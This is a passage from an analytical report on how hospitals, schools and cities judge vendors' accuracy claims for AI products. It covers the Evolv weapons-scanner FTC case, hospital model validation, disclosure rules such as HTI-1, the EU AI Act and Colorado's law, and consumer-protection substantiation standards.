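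In the regression by Erlei and colleagues, scores made up nearly two thirds of the loss people suffered when the share of bad systems doubled from 30% to 60%. The doubling cost people 39 coins per ten decisions without scores, and with scores they were still 14 coins behind. This is slightly weaker than their conclusion that the score can offset the doubling. They also report that people used the score less effectively as bad systems became more common. Part of that decline is unavoidable, because even someone who always picks a system with a high score will get a bad one 12.5% of the time in the first market and 75% of the time in the last.

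Participants with full information could see which system would be right nine times in ten, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 coins (18%) less than they would have by always delegating to that system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

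### From online participants to procurement teams

The participants were not professional buyers. Most had little experience of the tasks, they were playing for small sums, and the study took about 25 minutes. A hospital's procurement team, by contrast, can consult specialists, demand a trial and negotiate a price. In the experiment, the price never changed and no salesperson tried to persuade the participants.

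Some of these differences make the participants' mistakes more worrying. They got immediate, unambiguous feedback 30 times, while a hospital may wait years to learn whether an alarm helped. The accuracy scores misled participants at a fixed rate, but vendors can change their claims when buyers become harder to persuade. Organisations also have motives that the game left out. The Florida doctor, for example, said his hospital had bought Watson for marketing. The game is more like a doctor deciding whether to follow a tool's advice on one patient than a committee choosing a supplier, though a doctor can check the advice before acting on it.

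The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. On a yes-or-no question, users could be right 85% of the time by doing the opposite of what a 15%-accurate system advised. Most weak products are probably closer to guessing. If the bad systems had been right half the time, delegating blindly would have gained 3.3 coins per decision in the 60% market and lost only 0.3 in the 90% market. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust too little to the quality of the systems on offer, but the size of the losses depends heavily on how inaccurate the bad systems were designed to be.

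### The cost of doubting a true claim

A buyer who distrusts everything avoids bad products but also loses the benefit of good ones. In the experiment, refusing a system known to be good cost an average of 10.5 coins per decision, more than the 9.75 coins people lost by picking a system blindly when nine in ten were bad. Akerlof similarly argues that the cost of dishonesty in a market includes both the money cheated customers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives out.

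How sure a buyer needs to be that a product works depends on how well they would do without it. With the experiment's numbers, delegating is the better choice if the chance that a system is good is above (16.5 − 4.5) / (27 − 4.5), or about 53%. The threshold rises to 87% for somebody who gets 80% of the answers right alone, and falls to 20% for somebody who gets only 30% right. A hospital with experienced oncologists should therefore have wanted much stronger evidence for Watson's advice than the hospital in Mongolia that had none, assuming a bad recommendation did equal harm in both. But it might have done more harm in Mongolia, where the doctors were less able to catch one.

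Buyers cannot replace this kind of judgement by discounting all of a vendor's claims by a fixed amount. A hospital that discounted all of Epic's later claims because of the first sepsis alarm would have underrated the second alarm, and might have kept the first, which was worse.

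## How belief in a claim changes the safeguards a deployer keeps

Safeguards take time and money, so a deployer keeps the ones that seem worthwhile given how often it expects the system to fail. A hospital may ask a nurse to read every summary the system writes if it expects one in a thousand to be wrong, but see that as a waste of the nurse's time if it expects one in a hundred thousand. Expected failure rates also affect how many guards a school puts at its entrance, how often a hospital rechecks a model after launch, and whether staff still practise the procedure they would need if the system failed.

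### When a review pays for itself

For human review, the decision comes down to a simple rule. Reviewing an output pays when

p · d · H > c

Here p is the probability that the output contains an error, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, H is the harm from an uncaught error, and c is the cost of one review. The left side is the average harm a review prevents.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write summaries of patients' stays. Reviewers catch 80% of errors, a missed error does $50,000 of harm, and a review costs $2. The vendor claims an error rate of 1 in 100,000, similar to the figure Pieces Technologies advertised for its clinical software, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

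| Error rate | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (claimed) | $0.40 | $2 | Drop review |
| 1 in 20,000 | $2 | $2 | Either |
| 1 in 1,000 (true) | $40 | $2 | Keep review |

A hospital that believes the claim will drop the review, which is the right decision given the figures it has. If it produces 100,000 summaries a year, it saves $200,000 in reviewers' time. But the summaries contain 100 errors, and reviewers would have caught 80 of them, so dropping the review causes $4 million in harm.

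If the hospital keeps reviewing and the vendor's claim is true, it wastes $1.60 per summary, but if it stops reviewing and the claim is false, it loses $38 per summary. Review is therefore worth keeping if there is more than about a 4% chance that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Even a manager who is 95% sure of the vendor's figure should still pay for the reviewers.

Reviewers who have heard that the system is almost never wrong may also read less carefully, so their catch rate, d, may fall along with the expected error rate, p. Review would still be worth its cost at the true error rate if reviewers caught only one error in 20, but at the claimed rate even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $0.50 of harm per summary.

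Dropping review also removes the easiest way to find out that the claim is wrong. Reviewing the first 5,000 summaries would cost $10,000. Reviewers would catch about four errors at the true rate and almost certainly none at the claimed rate. Without review, the deployer may learn of an error only after it has hurt a patient and somebody has traced the harm to the summary.

### What Evolv told schools

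Guards check people at school entrances. Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) quotes advertising that promised screening without "stopping, removing coats or backpacks, or emptying pockets".

The staff who run weapons scanners can cost a school far more than the scanners. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that Granite School District paid $280,000 for a four-year lease, or $70,000 a year, plus $250,000 a year for security staff. Evolv's claim that its scanners cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors could therefore matter more to a school's budget than the price of the scanners.

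According to the FTC's complaint, as Ferguson summarises it, the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, while higher settings found more weapons but raised many more false alarms. On this account, a school that wanted better detection would need a larger staff. The FTC says that when Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to find more knives, the company said that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need extra staff.

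Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, show how much work the alerts can create. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, reports that over seven months the county's scanners made 145,460 scans and raised 33,515 alerts, of which staff confirmed 123 as weapons. Nearly a quarter of scans set off an alert, and about one alert in 272 was correct. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to check about 230 every morning. Most alerts will be false when weapons are this rare, but a false alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 1,450 false alerts instead of the more than 33,000 recorded.

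The complaint's second count concerned a field test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv advertised the centre's report as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. It also alleged that Evolv had disclosed none of this.

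Evolv released a 25-page version of the report, but a 52-page version became public when the security research firm IPVM received it by mistake in response to a records request. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the longer version shows that the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and detected only 58% of knives. The knife figure comes from just 24 walk-throughs (Blad 2023, *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons*). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, though even 76% is far short of detecting all weapons.

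### How Utica came to rely on the scanners

A student was stabbed at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, in October 2022. The district had spent $3.7 million on Evolv scanners for its 13 schools. The superintendent at the time told the school board that the scanners would stop all weapons from entering, and the board approved the purchase.

Brian Nolan, who became acting superintendent, gave a different account. He told the local radio station WIBX 950 that Evolv had made clear to the district from the start that it had not designed the system to detect knives. If he is right, the correct information reached the district but not the people who voted on the contract. Nolan also thought the scanners were better suited to stadiums, where the main danger is a gun that could kill many people, than to high schools, where he said students' usual weapon is a knife.

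Gizmodo reports that after the stabbing, staff found three more knives on students who said they had walked through the scanners. Nolan told Blad that, according to a member of staff, a police officer visiting another school as a parent had walked through a scanner with his service weapon without setting off an alarm. The district replaced the scanners at the high school with metal detectors and bag scanners. Students took longer to get in, but administrators were more confident of finding knives.

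The elementary and middle schools kept their Evolv scanners and turned them up to the highest sensitivity. One young girl's metal lunch box set off an alarm, and the search that followed left her in tears.

Utica could have bought metal detectors and bag scanners before the stabbing. A board that expected the Evolv system to miss two knives in five might have bought it to find guns and added bag checks to find knives. Atlanta's schools did something similar, putting Evolv scanners at some busy entrances and metal detectors at others, along with tip lines and security cameras. Atlanta confiscated seven guns, down from 30 at the same point in the previous school year. Fewer students may have brought guns, but the number would also have fallen if the scanners missed more of them. Some students had also passed guns in through windows and side doors.

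The injured student later sued Evolv, alleging that the company had misrepresented its technology and was responsible for the stabbing (Louisville Public Media, *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors*, 2023).

### The order and Evolv's response

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no penalty. It may still make claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour costs, but only if they are not misleading and it already has reliable evidence that they are true.

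The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts without owing future fees. It covered schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but excluded those that had:

- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying;
- bought 15 or more scanners; or
- bought and installed more scanners over 45 days after first using them.

The pilot and repeat-purchase exclusions removed customers who had used the scanners before buying them or buying more, and so had evidence besides Evolv's claims. The schools that could cancel were more likely to have relied on those claims, although some may have tested the scanners in shorter trials.

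The contracts gave schools no right to cancel. Holyoak (2024) notes in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that without one, Evolv could have recovered all the remaining fees from a school that left early. She supported the complaint but opposed giving schools a right to cancel, because she thought the FTC lacked the power to change contracts in this kind of case. Ferguson disagreed, though he placed that remedy at "the very edge" of the agency's authority.

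Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company says the inquiry concerned past marketing language, that the FTC did not challenge the technology's "fundamental effectiveness", and that it had always encouraged customers to test products for themselves. The statement about effectiveness is a favorable reading of the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

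Evolv's co-founder Anil Chitkara had made a better argument in written answers to Blad in 2023. He wrote that publishing a scanner's weaknesses gives attackers a "blueprint", so Evolv kept its public marketing unspecific and explained the system's limits privately to customers' security staff. This is consistent with Nolan's account of Utica. But private warnings do not help a school board if nobody passes them on. Secrecy also justifies saying little about knives, but it does not justify advertising that a scanner detects all weapons.

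Chitkara also wrote that customers had used the scanners to find 93,000 guns and 83,000 knives in 2022. These counts leave out the weapons the scanners missed. If the scanners detected 58% of knives everywhere, as they did in the field test, they would have missed about 60,000 knives that year.

### Which hospitals check their models

Testing a model on local data is also a safeguard, and a hospital that trusts the vendor's figures may skip it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the American Hospital Association's surveys to measure how many hospitals with predictive models evaluated most or all of them. Everson and colleagues analysed the 2024 survey with a different sample and weighting and got somewhat lower figures.

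| Evaluation of most or all models | 2023, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Huang and colleagues | 2024, Everson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not reported | 58.1% | 53.3% |

Testing became more common between the two years, but many hospitals still did little. Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of evaluation for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none. The survey did not measure how good the tests were or whether hospitals changed anything after a bad result.

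In 2023, independent hospitals tested less than hospitals in larger health systems, according to earlier research that Everson and colleagues cite. Cost may be one reason. If a validation study costs $40,000, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year pays $1 per admission, and one with 2,000 pays $20.

Smaller hospitals, which can least afford to check a vendor's figure, also get the least precise answers when they do, because they have fewer cases. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases in a year and its alarm catches 30 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

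Some hospitals do not know whose figures they are relying on. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A rise that large in one year may partly reflect a change in how people answered the question. But a hospital that does not know who built a model will struggle to find out how the developer tested it.

Hospitals that test AI more thoroughly may also be slower to adopt new tools. Of the hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation, 40% already used generative AI in 2024 and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one kind, 61% used it and 18% planned to. These figures cover a single year, so they do not show that testing caused the delay, but they suggest that many of the first hospitals to use generative AI had less practice at checking what they bought.

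These figures don't show how much hospitals trusted their vendors. A hospital that skipped a test because it believed the vendor's claims gave the same survey answer as one that skipped it because it had no data analyst.

### When the contract rules out a repair

A deployer that discovers a problem may not be free to fix it. Many colleges buy early warning systems, which predict which students will fail to finish their courses so that advisers can offer help. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fairness Theatre* that vendors' contracts generally bar colleges from seeing or changing the model. A college can change some of the input data and adjust the output scores, but it can't retrain the model or redefine what it predicts.

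Their paper describes an imaginary adviser with a list of 40 students whom a model has flagged as at risk. One, the first in her family to attend college, is doing well, but the model flagged her largely because of her background. An international student in his first semester is struggling, but he is not on the list because earlier international students completed their courses at high rates. The adviser doesn't hear of him until he fails to register for the next term.

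McConvey and colleagues tested whether a college could correct such errors without access to the model. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and a prediction system built for research, and followed the restrictions that a vendor's contract would typically impose. They tried six published methods for making predictions fairer.

The methods moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off because, as implemented, they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on a college's dashboard improve but the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

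Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even if the college owned the model. When groups succeed at different rates, no method can in general make scores equally well calibrated for every group, equalise error rates and flag the same share of each group all at once. The contract adds a further limit. If the model gives a struggling student and a thriving one from the same group the same score, changing that group's threshold will flag both or neither. To tell them apart, the college needs better information, such as recent attendance, and a way to use it in the prediction.

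The study covered one college and simulated the restrictions, so it does not show how any commercial product performs. It also does not show that owning the model would have solved the problem, because the researchers did not compare the six methods with retraining. A college can also use safeguards outside the software, such as letting students ask for an adviser or having advisers contact every first-semester student. But a college that trusted the vendor's figures when it signed the contract may not have budgeted for the extra advisers.

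### Whether the claims caused the missing safeguards

Buyers know that vendors exaggerate, and some schools chose Evolv for reasons that did not depend on its boldest claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that schools in Upper Darby, Pennsylvania, began using Evolv's scanners in December 2024, after staff found a loaded gun at the high school. "We're looking for guns," the superintendent said, and he considered the knife found on the first day a bonus. A California district's safety director told Cera and Koppelman that he had police walk through the scanners with every weapon they could think of before he relied on them. Other buyers may care little about performance, like the Florida hospital that bought Watson for its marketing value.

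Most schools also kept the scanners when they had the chance to cancel their contracts. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept their contracts and that four of them had bought more scanners. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating. Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

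This is good evidence that many customers found the scanners useful, but weaker evidence about what they believed when they bought them. By early 2025 the eligible schools' contracts were at least a year and a half old, so most schools had probably learned what the scanners missed and adjusted their staffing. Replacing the scanners would also have meant buying other equipment and retraining guards. Some of the praise comes from sources with a financial interest, since a fund affiliated with Cera and Koppelman's publisher held Evolv shares when their article appeared.

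The Utica case comes closest to showing that a claim changed a decision, because the board approved the contract after hearing that the scanners would stop all weapons. But the promise came from the superintendent, and it is unclear whether he took it from Evolv's advertising or misunderstood what the company had told him. The board might also have bought the scanners without that promise. To isolate the effect of the claim, researchers would need to compare schools that heard different figures for the same scanner and record how many guards and bag checks each school kept.

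In the experiment with 330 online participants, accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people relied on AI, which gives some support to the sceptics. But a hospital that drops a review usually drops it for every patient rather than deciding case by case.

Discounting a claim protects a deployer only if the discount is large enough. In the hospital example, a manager who assumes the true error rate is four times the vendor's figure expects one error in 25,000 summaries. Each review then seems to prevent only $1.60 of harm, so the manager still drops the reviews. The manager would keep them only if the assumed error rate were more than five times the vendor's figure, and the true rate is 100 times the vendor's figure.

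## What vendors disclose to buyers and what they leave out

A manager who knew how a vendor counted errors would not have to guess how far to discount the vendor's error rate. There are three main places to look for this information. The first is the model card, a developer's short description of how an AI model behaves, where it fails and what people should use it for. The second is the vendor's answers to a procurement questionnaire, a list of questions that a buyer sends to vendors before choosing one. The third is the documents that some laws require vendors to give buyers, though several of these rules are changing.

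### The GovAI FactSheet

American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and more than 600 public bodies have since joined. The coalition's questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. It draws on earlier documents, including a factsheet that IBM proposed in 2019. Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition, which publishes the answers in a searchable registry. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, so each city has to judge the quality of the answers itself.

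In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

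Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. In one of the better answers, the vendor of a tool for reviewing permit applications wrote that the tool had learned from municipalities' old project files but did not name the municipalities. A city could not tell whether the files came from places with building rules like its own.

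Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without including a number. Vendors that did report a score typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public test set. Using a private test set can be reasonable, since a vendor can tune its product to a public one, and there may be no public set for a task like reviewing permits. But buyers then depend entirely on the vendor's description of the test, which these forms seldom included.

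Many answers left out what a buyer would most want to know:

| Subject | What a vendor wrote | What a buyer would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "tens of thousands of images" | Images of what, and from where? |
| Performance | "high accuracy" | How high, and on what data? |
| Poor operating conditions | Outcomes "totally depend on the use case" | In which uses has it done badly? |
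| Bias | "a mandatory human review process" | How often do the reviewers overrule the system? |

The scores measure what vendors wrote on one form, which may be less than they know or would share in a meeting. Hundreds of vendors have used the FactSheet, so these 39 forms may not be typical.

### Why vendors wrote so little

Vendors treated the form partly as advertising. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another wanted more room to show how it differed from competitors. In their answers, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and described a chatbot as "tireless". When asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. Buyers will want to know this, but they cannot tell from it how many of the faster reports were wrong. Some officials encouraged this kind of answer.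 A finance specialist in a small city wanted to hear only how the product would solve the problem, without technical detail.

Vendors also had reasons to hold information back. Anyone can request documents from a government agency under public records laws, so competitors may learn what a company tells a city about its methods. This particularly worried small firms without lawyers to advise them. One vendor said it would leave its methods off the form because "that's our edge".

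Concern about legal exposure also favours vague language. A regulator or an unhappy customer can test a vendor's claim that its chatbot is right 90% of the time, but nobody can test a claim that it is revolutionary.

Other vendors could not answer some of the questions. Many build their products on models licensed from companies such as OpenAI and have no access to the original training data. Several people suggested that the form include standard answers for the common models because, as one put it, "everyone is using GPT".

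These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. A firm that licenses a model may be unable to describe the data used to train it, but it can still test its own product on 500 questions and publish the number of wrong answers without revealing its prompts or code. The real objection may be that publishing this number would let a competitor with a better score advertise the difference.

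Public records laws can also reveal what vendors and agencies would rather not publish, as when a records request produced the longer report on Evolv's scanners. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health care AI, describes a more recent case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, a result that a vendor's form is unlikely to include.

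Some agencies got more out of the FactSheet by treating it as the start of a conversation. A city privacy specialist said that one vendor had answered imperfectly but in good faith because it knew the questions weren't a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form this way and advise the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone. But if a vendor explains something only in a meeting, the people who approve the contract may never hear it, as may have happened in Utica.

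### The American rule on model cards in hospitals

Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required something close to a model card for predictive tools supplied with certified electronic records software. Companies that supply these tools with the software must give users 31 pieces of information about each one, known as source attributes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs the certification programme. Participation is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

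The attributes included who had built the tool and who had paid for it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists others:

- the tool's output, its intended use and the uses it was not meant for;
- descriptions of the training and test data;
- how valid and fair its predictions were on the test data;
- the same results on external data, when available;
- studies of its use and of outcomes, when available;
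- a schedule for continuing to validate it.

The words "when available" meant that a company had to report an external test if one existed, but didn't have to run one. Even so, a hospital that found this part of the card empty learned something important about the product. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the rule was also limited to tools supplied as part of certified software, so a tool that a hospital bought separately could fall outside it. Many hospitals get predictive tools from third-party developers.

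In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still ends the model cards, and it also drops the duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

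According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC adds that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure does not show what the model cards cost.

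A large majority of the public comments opposed ending the cards. Some said the main readers were hospitals' procurement, governance and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems right, because a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alarm has time to study how the company validated it, while a doctor on a night shift does not. How often clinicians opened the cards is therefore weak evidence of whether the cards were useful, although the commenters' argument does not show that committees made better decisions with them.

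The FDA is a poor substitute for vendor disclosure because some clinical software needs no clearance and the agency's public summaries often omit basic results. Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and probably nobody whose job is to draft such terms. After the purchase, a hospital can also compare a written figure with the tool's performance on its own wards.

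### Europe's instructions for use

The EU's AI Act also obliges vendors to inform deployers, but only about systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 13 of the Act requires instructions for use to accompany each system. They have to state:

- the system's intended purpose;
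- its level of accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and any known circumstances that could affect it;
- known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people, and relevant information about the training, validation and test data;
- how people should oversee the system, and what maintenance it needs.

Because the Act defines performance by a system's intended purpose, a vendor should not be able to satisfy Article 13 with a performance figure from a different use. But Article 13 does not set a minimum sample size or a common test, so two vendors could both comply with figures that a buyer cannot compare.

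The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A buyer should check which timetable is in force before telling a vendor that it must supply the instructions.

### What Colorado developers will have to tell deployers

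Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties had taken effect. The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. From 1 January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must give deployers:

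- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review;
- the information that deployers need for their own notices to the public.

Developers must also tell deployers about updates likely to change the system's performance. They may protect trade secrets, but they must tell the deployer if they withhold information it needs for those public notices.

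The list includes no performance figures. A low accuracy rate might count as a known limitation, but only if the developer has measured it, so a company that runs fewer tests will have fewer limitations to disclose. The words "to the extent known" also allow vendors that license models from other companies to report truthfully that they do not know what data went into them.

| | HTI-1 | Article 13 | Colorado |
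|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Required | Required | Required |
| Training data | Description | Where appropriate | Categories, as far as known |
| Performance figures | Required on test data; on external data when available | Accuracy and metrics | Not listed |
| Start or end | Ends 28 December 2026 | 2026 and 2027 originally; delay proposed | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. A deployer that receives a useless document can complain, but the law gives it no new right to sue.

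In May 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the start date of Colorado's AI law. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override some state AI laws, and it named Colorado's as an example. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC was concerned that liability for discriminatory outcomes could lead companies to alter what their systems produce. The duty to give deployers documents is a separate part of the law.

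### Rewriting a vague claim

In one of the few FactSheets with a number, the vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't do much with this figure because "internal testing" might mean 20 questions or 20,000, and the vendor's own staff may have written them.

Suppose that the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about building permits. With invented results, the vendor could have written this instead:

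> We tested version 3.2 in June 2026 on 600 building-permit questions that residents had sent to three cities. We had not used these questions to build or adjust the chatbot. At the default confidence setting, it answered 500 questions and passed 100 to city staff. Two permit officers checked each answer against the current rules and judged 450 correct (90%, 95% confidence interval 87% to 92%). Of the 50 wrong answers, 30 left out a required document, 15 gave an old fee, and 5 told residents they did not need a permit when they did. All the questions were in English.

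The figure is still 90%, but a city can now use it to plan. If residents send 6,000 similar questions a month, the chatbot will pass about 1,000 to staff and answer 5,000, about 500 of them incorrectly. It will wrongly tell about 50 people a month that they don't need a permit. Being quoted an old fee is a nuisance, but someone who builds an extension without a permit may have to tear it down. The city might therefore have staff check every answer that no permit is needed, but not the others.

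The vendor's advertised accuracy of 90% counts only the questions the chatbot attempted. The chatbot correctly answered 450 of the 600 questions residents asked, or 75%. The vendor could probably advertise a higher accuracy by raising the confidence threshold, but the chatbot would then pass more questions to staff. A city that hopes to save on staff needs both percentages.

**Sample size.** Eighteen correct answers out of 20 would also be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Even with 500 answers, the rate of rare mistakes remains very uncertain. With five dangerous answers in the test, the city could plausibly see anywhere from about 20 to 115 a month.

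When a vendor discloses the task, test data and date of a chatbot test, a city with many Spanish-speaking residents can see that the vendor has not tested the chatbot in Spanish, and one that changed its building code in September can see that the test came before the change. If the vendor later replaces the underlying model, buyers can tell from the version number that the result belongs to an older product.

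None of these details would help a competitor copy the chatbot, and they wouldn't take much work to produce. If each officer spent five minutes on each of the 500 answers, the checking would take about 83 hours in total. The statement still describes the vendor's own test, and the vendor might have chosen three cities where the chatbot did well. But a buyer could repeat the test on a few hundred questions from its own residents, which it couldn't do from the original claim.

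### Short labels and full documentation

An official comparing five chatbots is unlikely to read five long technical reports, and may not understand them. Kuehnert and colleagues found that both vendors and agencies doubted whether agencies had the expertise to interpret very detailed disclosures. Open-ended questions also make products harder to compare, because each vendor can choose the measure that suits it. If one vendor reports time saved and another reports accuracy, a buyer cannot tell which product is better.

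A short label with fixed fields would solve part of this problem, because vendors would have to give specific information instead of general assurances. New York City does something similar for automated hiring tools. Its law requires bias audits to report an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often.

Buyers can compare performance labels only if the tests behind them are comparable. If two vendors of sepsis alarms each picked the definition of sepsis that suited its product, the worse alarm could get the better label. A single number would also hide how much a tool's performance varies between hospitals. And once buyers choose by that number, vendors have a reason to improve it even if the tool gets worse in other ways.

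If organisations behave like the online participants who saw accuracy scores, a short label will help them choose between products but will do little to help them decide which safeguards to keep. To decide that, they need to know what kinds of error the product makes, the threshold used and the test conditions, which don't fit in a short label.

Vendors have to write full documentation and keep it up to date, which is harder for a small company, and most users will never open it. It is still useful if one specialist at the hospital or city reads it before the purchase, or if someone later needs to find out why the product failed. HTI-1 allowed for both ordinary users and specialists, since companies could show the information on screen or put it behind a link. If clinicians ignored the cards, ONC could have shortened what clinicians saw and kept the rest for the purchasing committee.

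The best arrangement is probably for vendors to give buyers a one-page summary in a fixed format, along with the full test report. The summary would contain the details in the rewritten chatbot claim. Regulators can order a single company to explain its figures when they settle a case against it, but a common format would give buyers this information before anything had gone wrong.

The format should also require vendors to write "not tested" where they have no result, because buyers are often not wary enough of omissions. A buyer may not notice that a brochure never mentions Spanish, but would find it harder to overlook a line reading "Accuracy in Spanish: not tested".

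## How consumer protection law deals with false claims about AI

American vendors can usually choose whether to publish an error rate, but if they publish one, consumer protection law requires them to already have evidence for it. The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". States have similar laws. In 2024 Texas used its law against Pieces Technologies, whose advertised error rate was the basis for the claim in the earlier example of hospital summaries.

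### Deception and substantiation

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances and likely to affect the customer's choice. Suppose a vendor advertises that its sepsis alarm catches 95% of cases, but its own tests show 60%. The claim is deceptive because a reasonable hospital manager would take the figure literally and might buy the alarm because of it. The FTC does not have to prove that the vendor meant to deceive anyone or that a patient came to harm.

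A vendor can also break the law by advertising a figure that nobody has shown to be false. The FTC requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it, a duty known as substantiation. If a vendor advertises a guess of 95% and a later study confirms it, the advertisement was still unlawful. This makes enforcement easier, because the FTC can ask for the vendor's evidence instead of testing the product.

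The amount of evidence a vendor needs depends on the claim. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists six factors, which the FTC set out in a case about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment:

- the type of claim;
- the type of product;
- the benefits of the claim if it is true;
- how easily the company could get evidence;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

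For AI, the factors that determine how much evidence a claim needs can conflict. A false claim about rare but dangerous errors could kill a patient, which argues for strong evidence, but rare errors are the most expensive to measure. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standards for AI performance claims as still developing, though the firm expects them to require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

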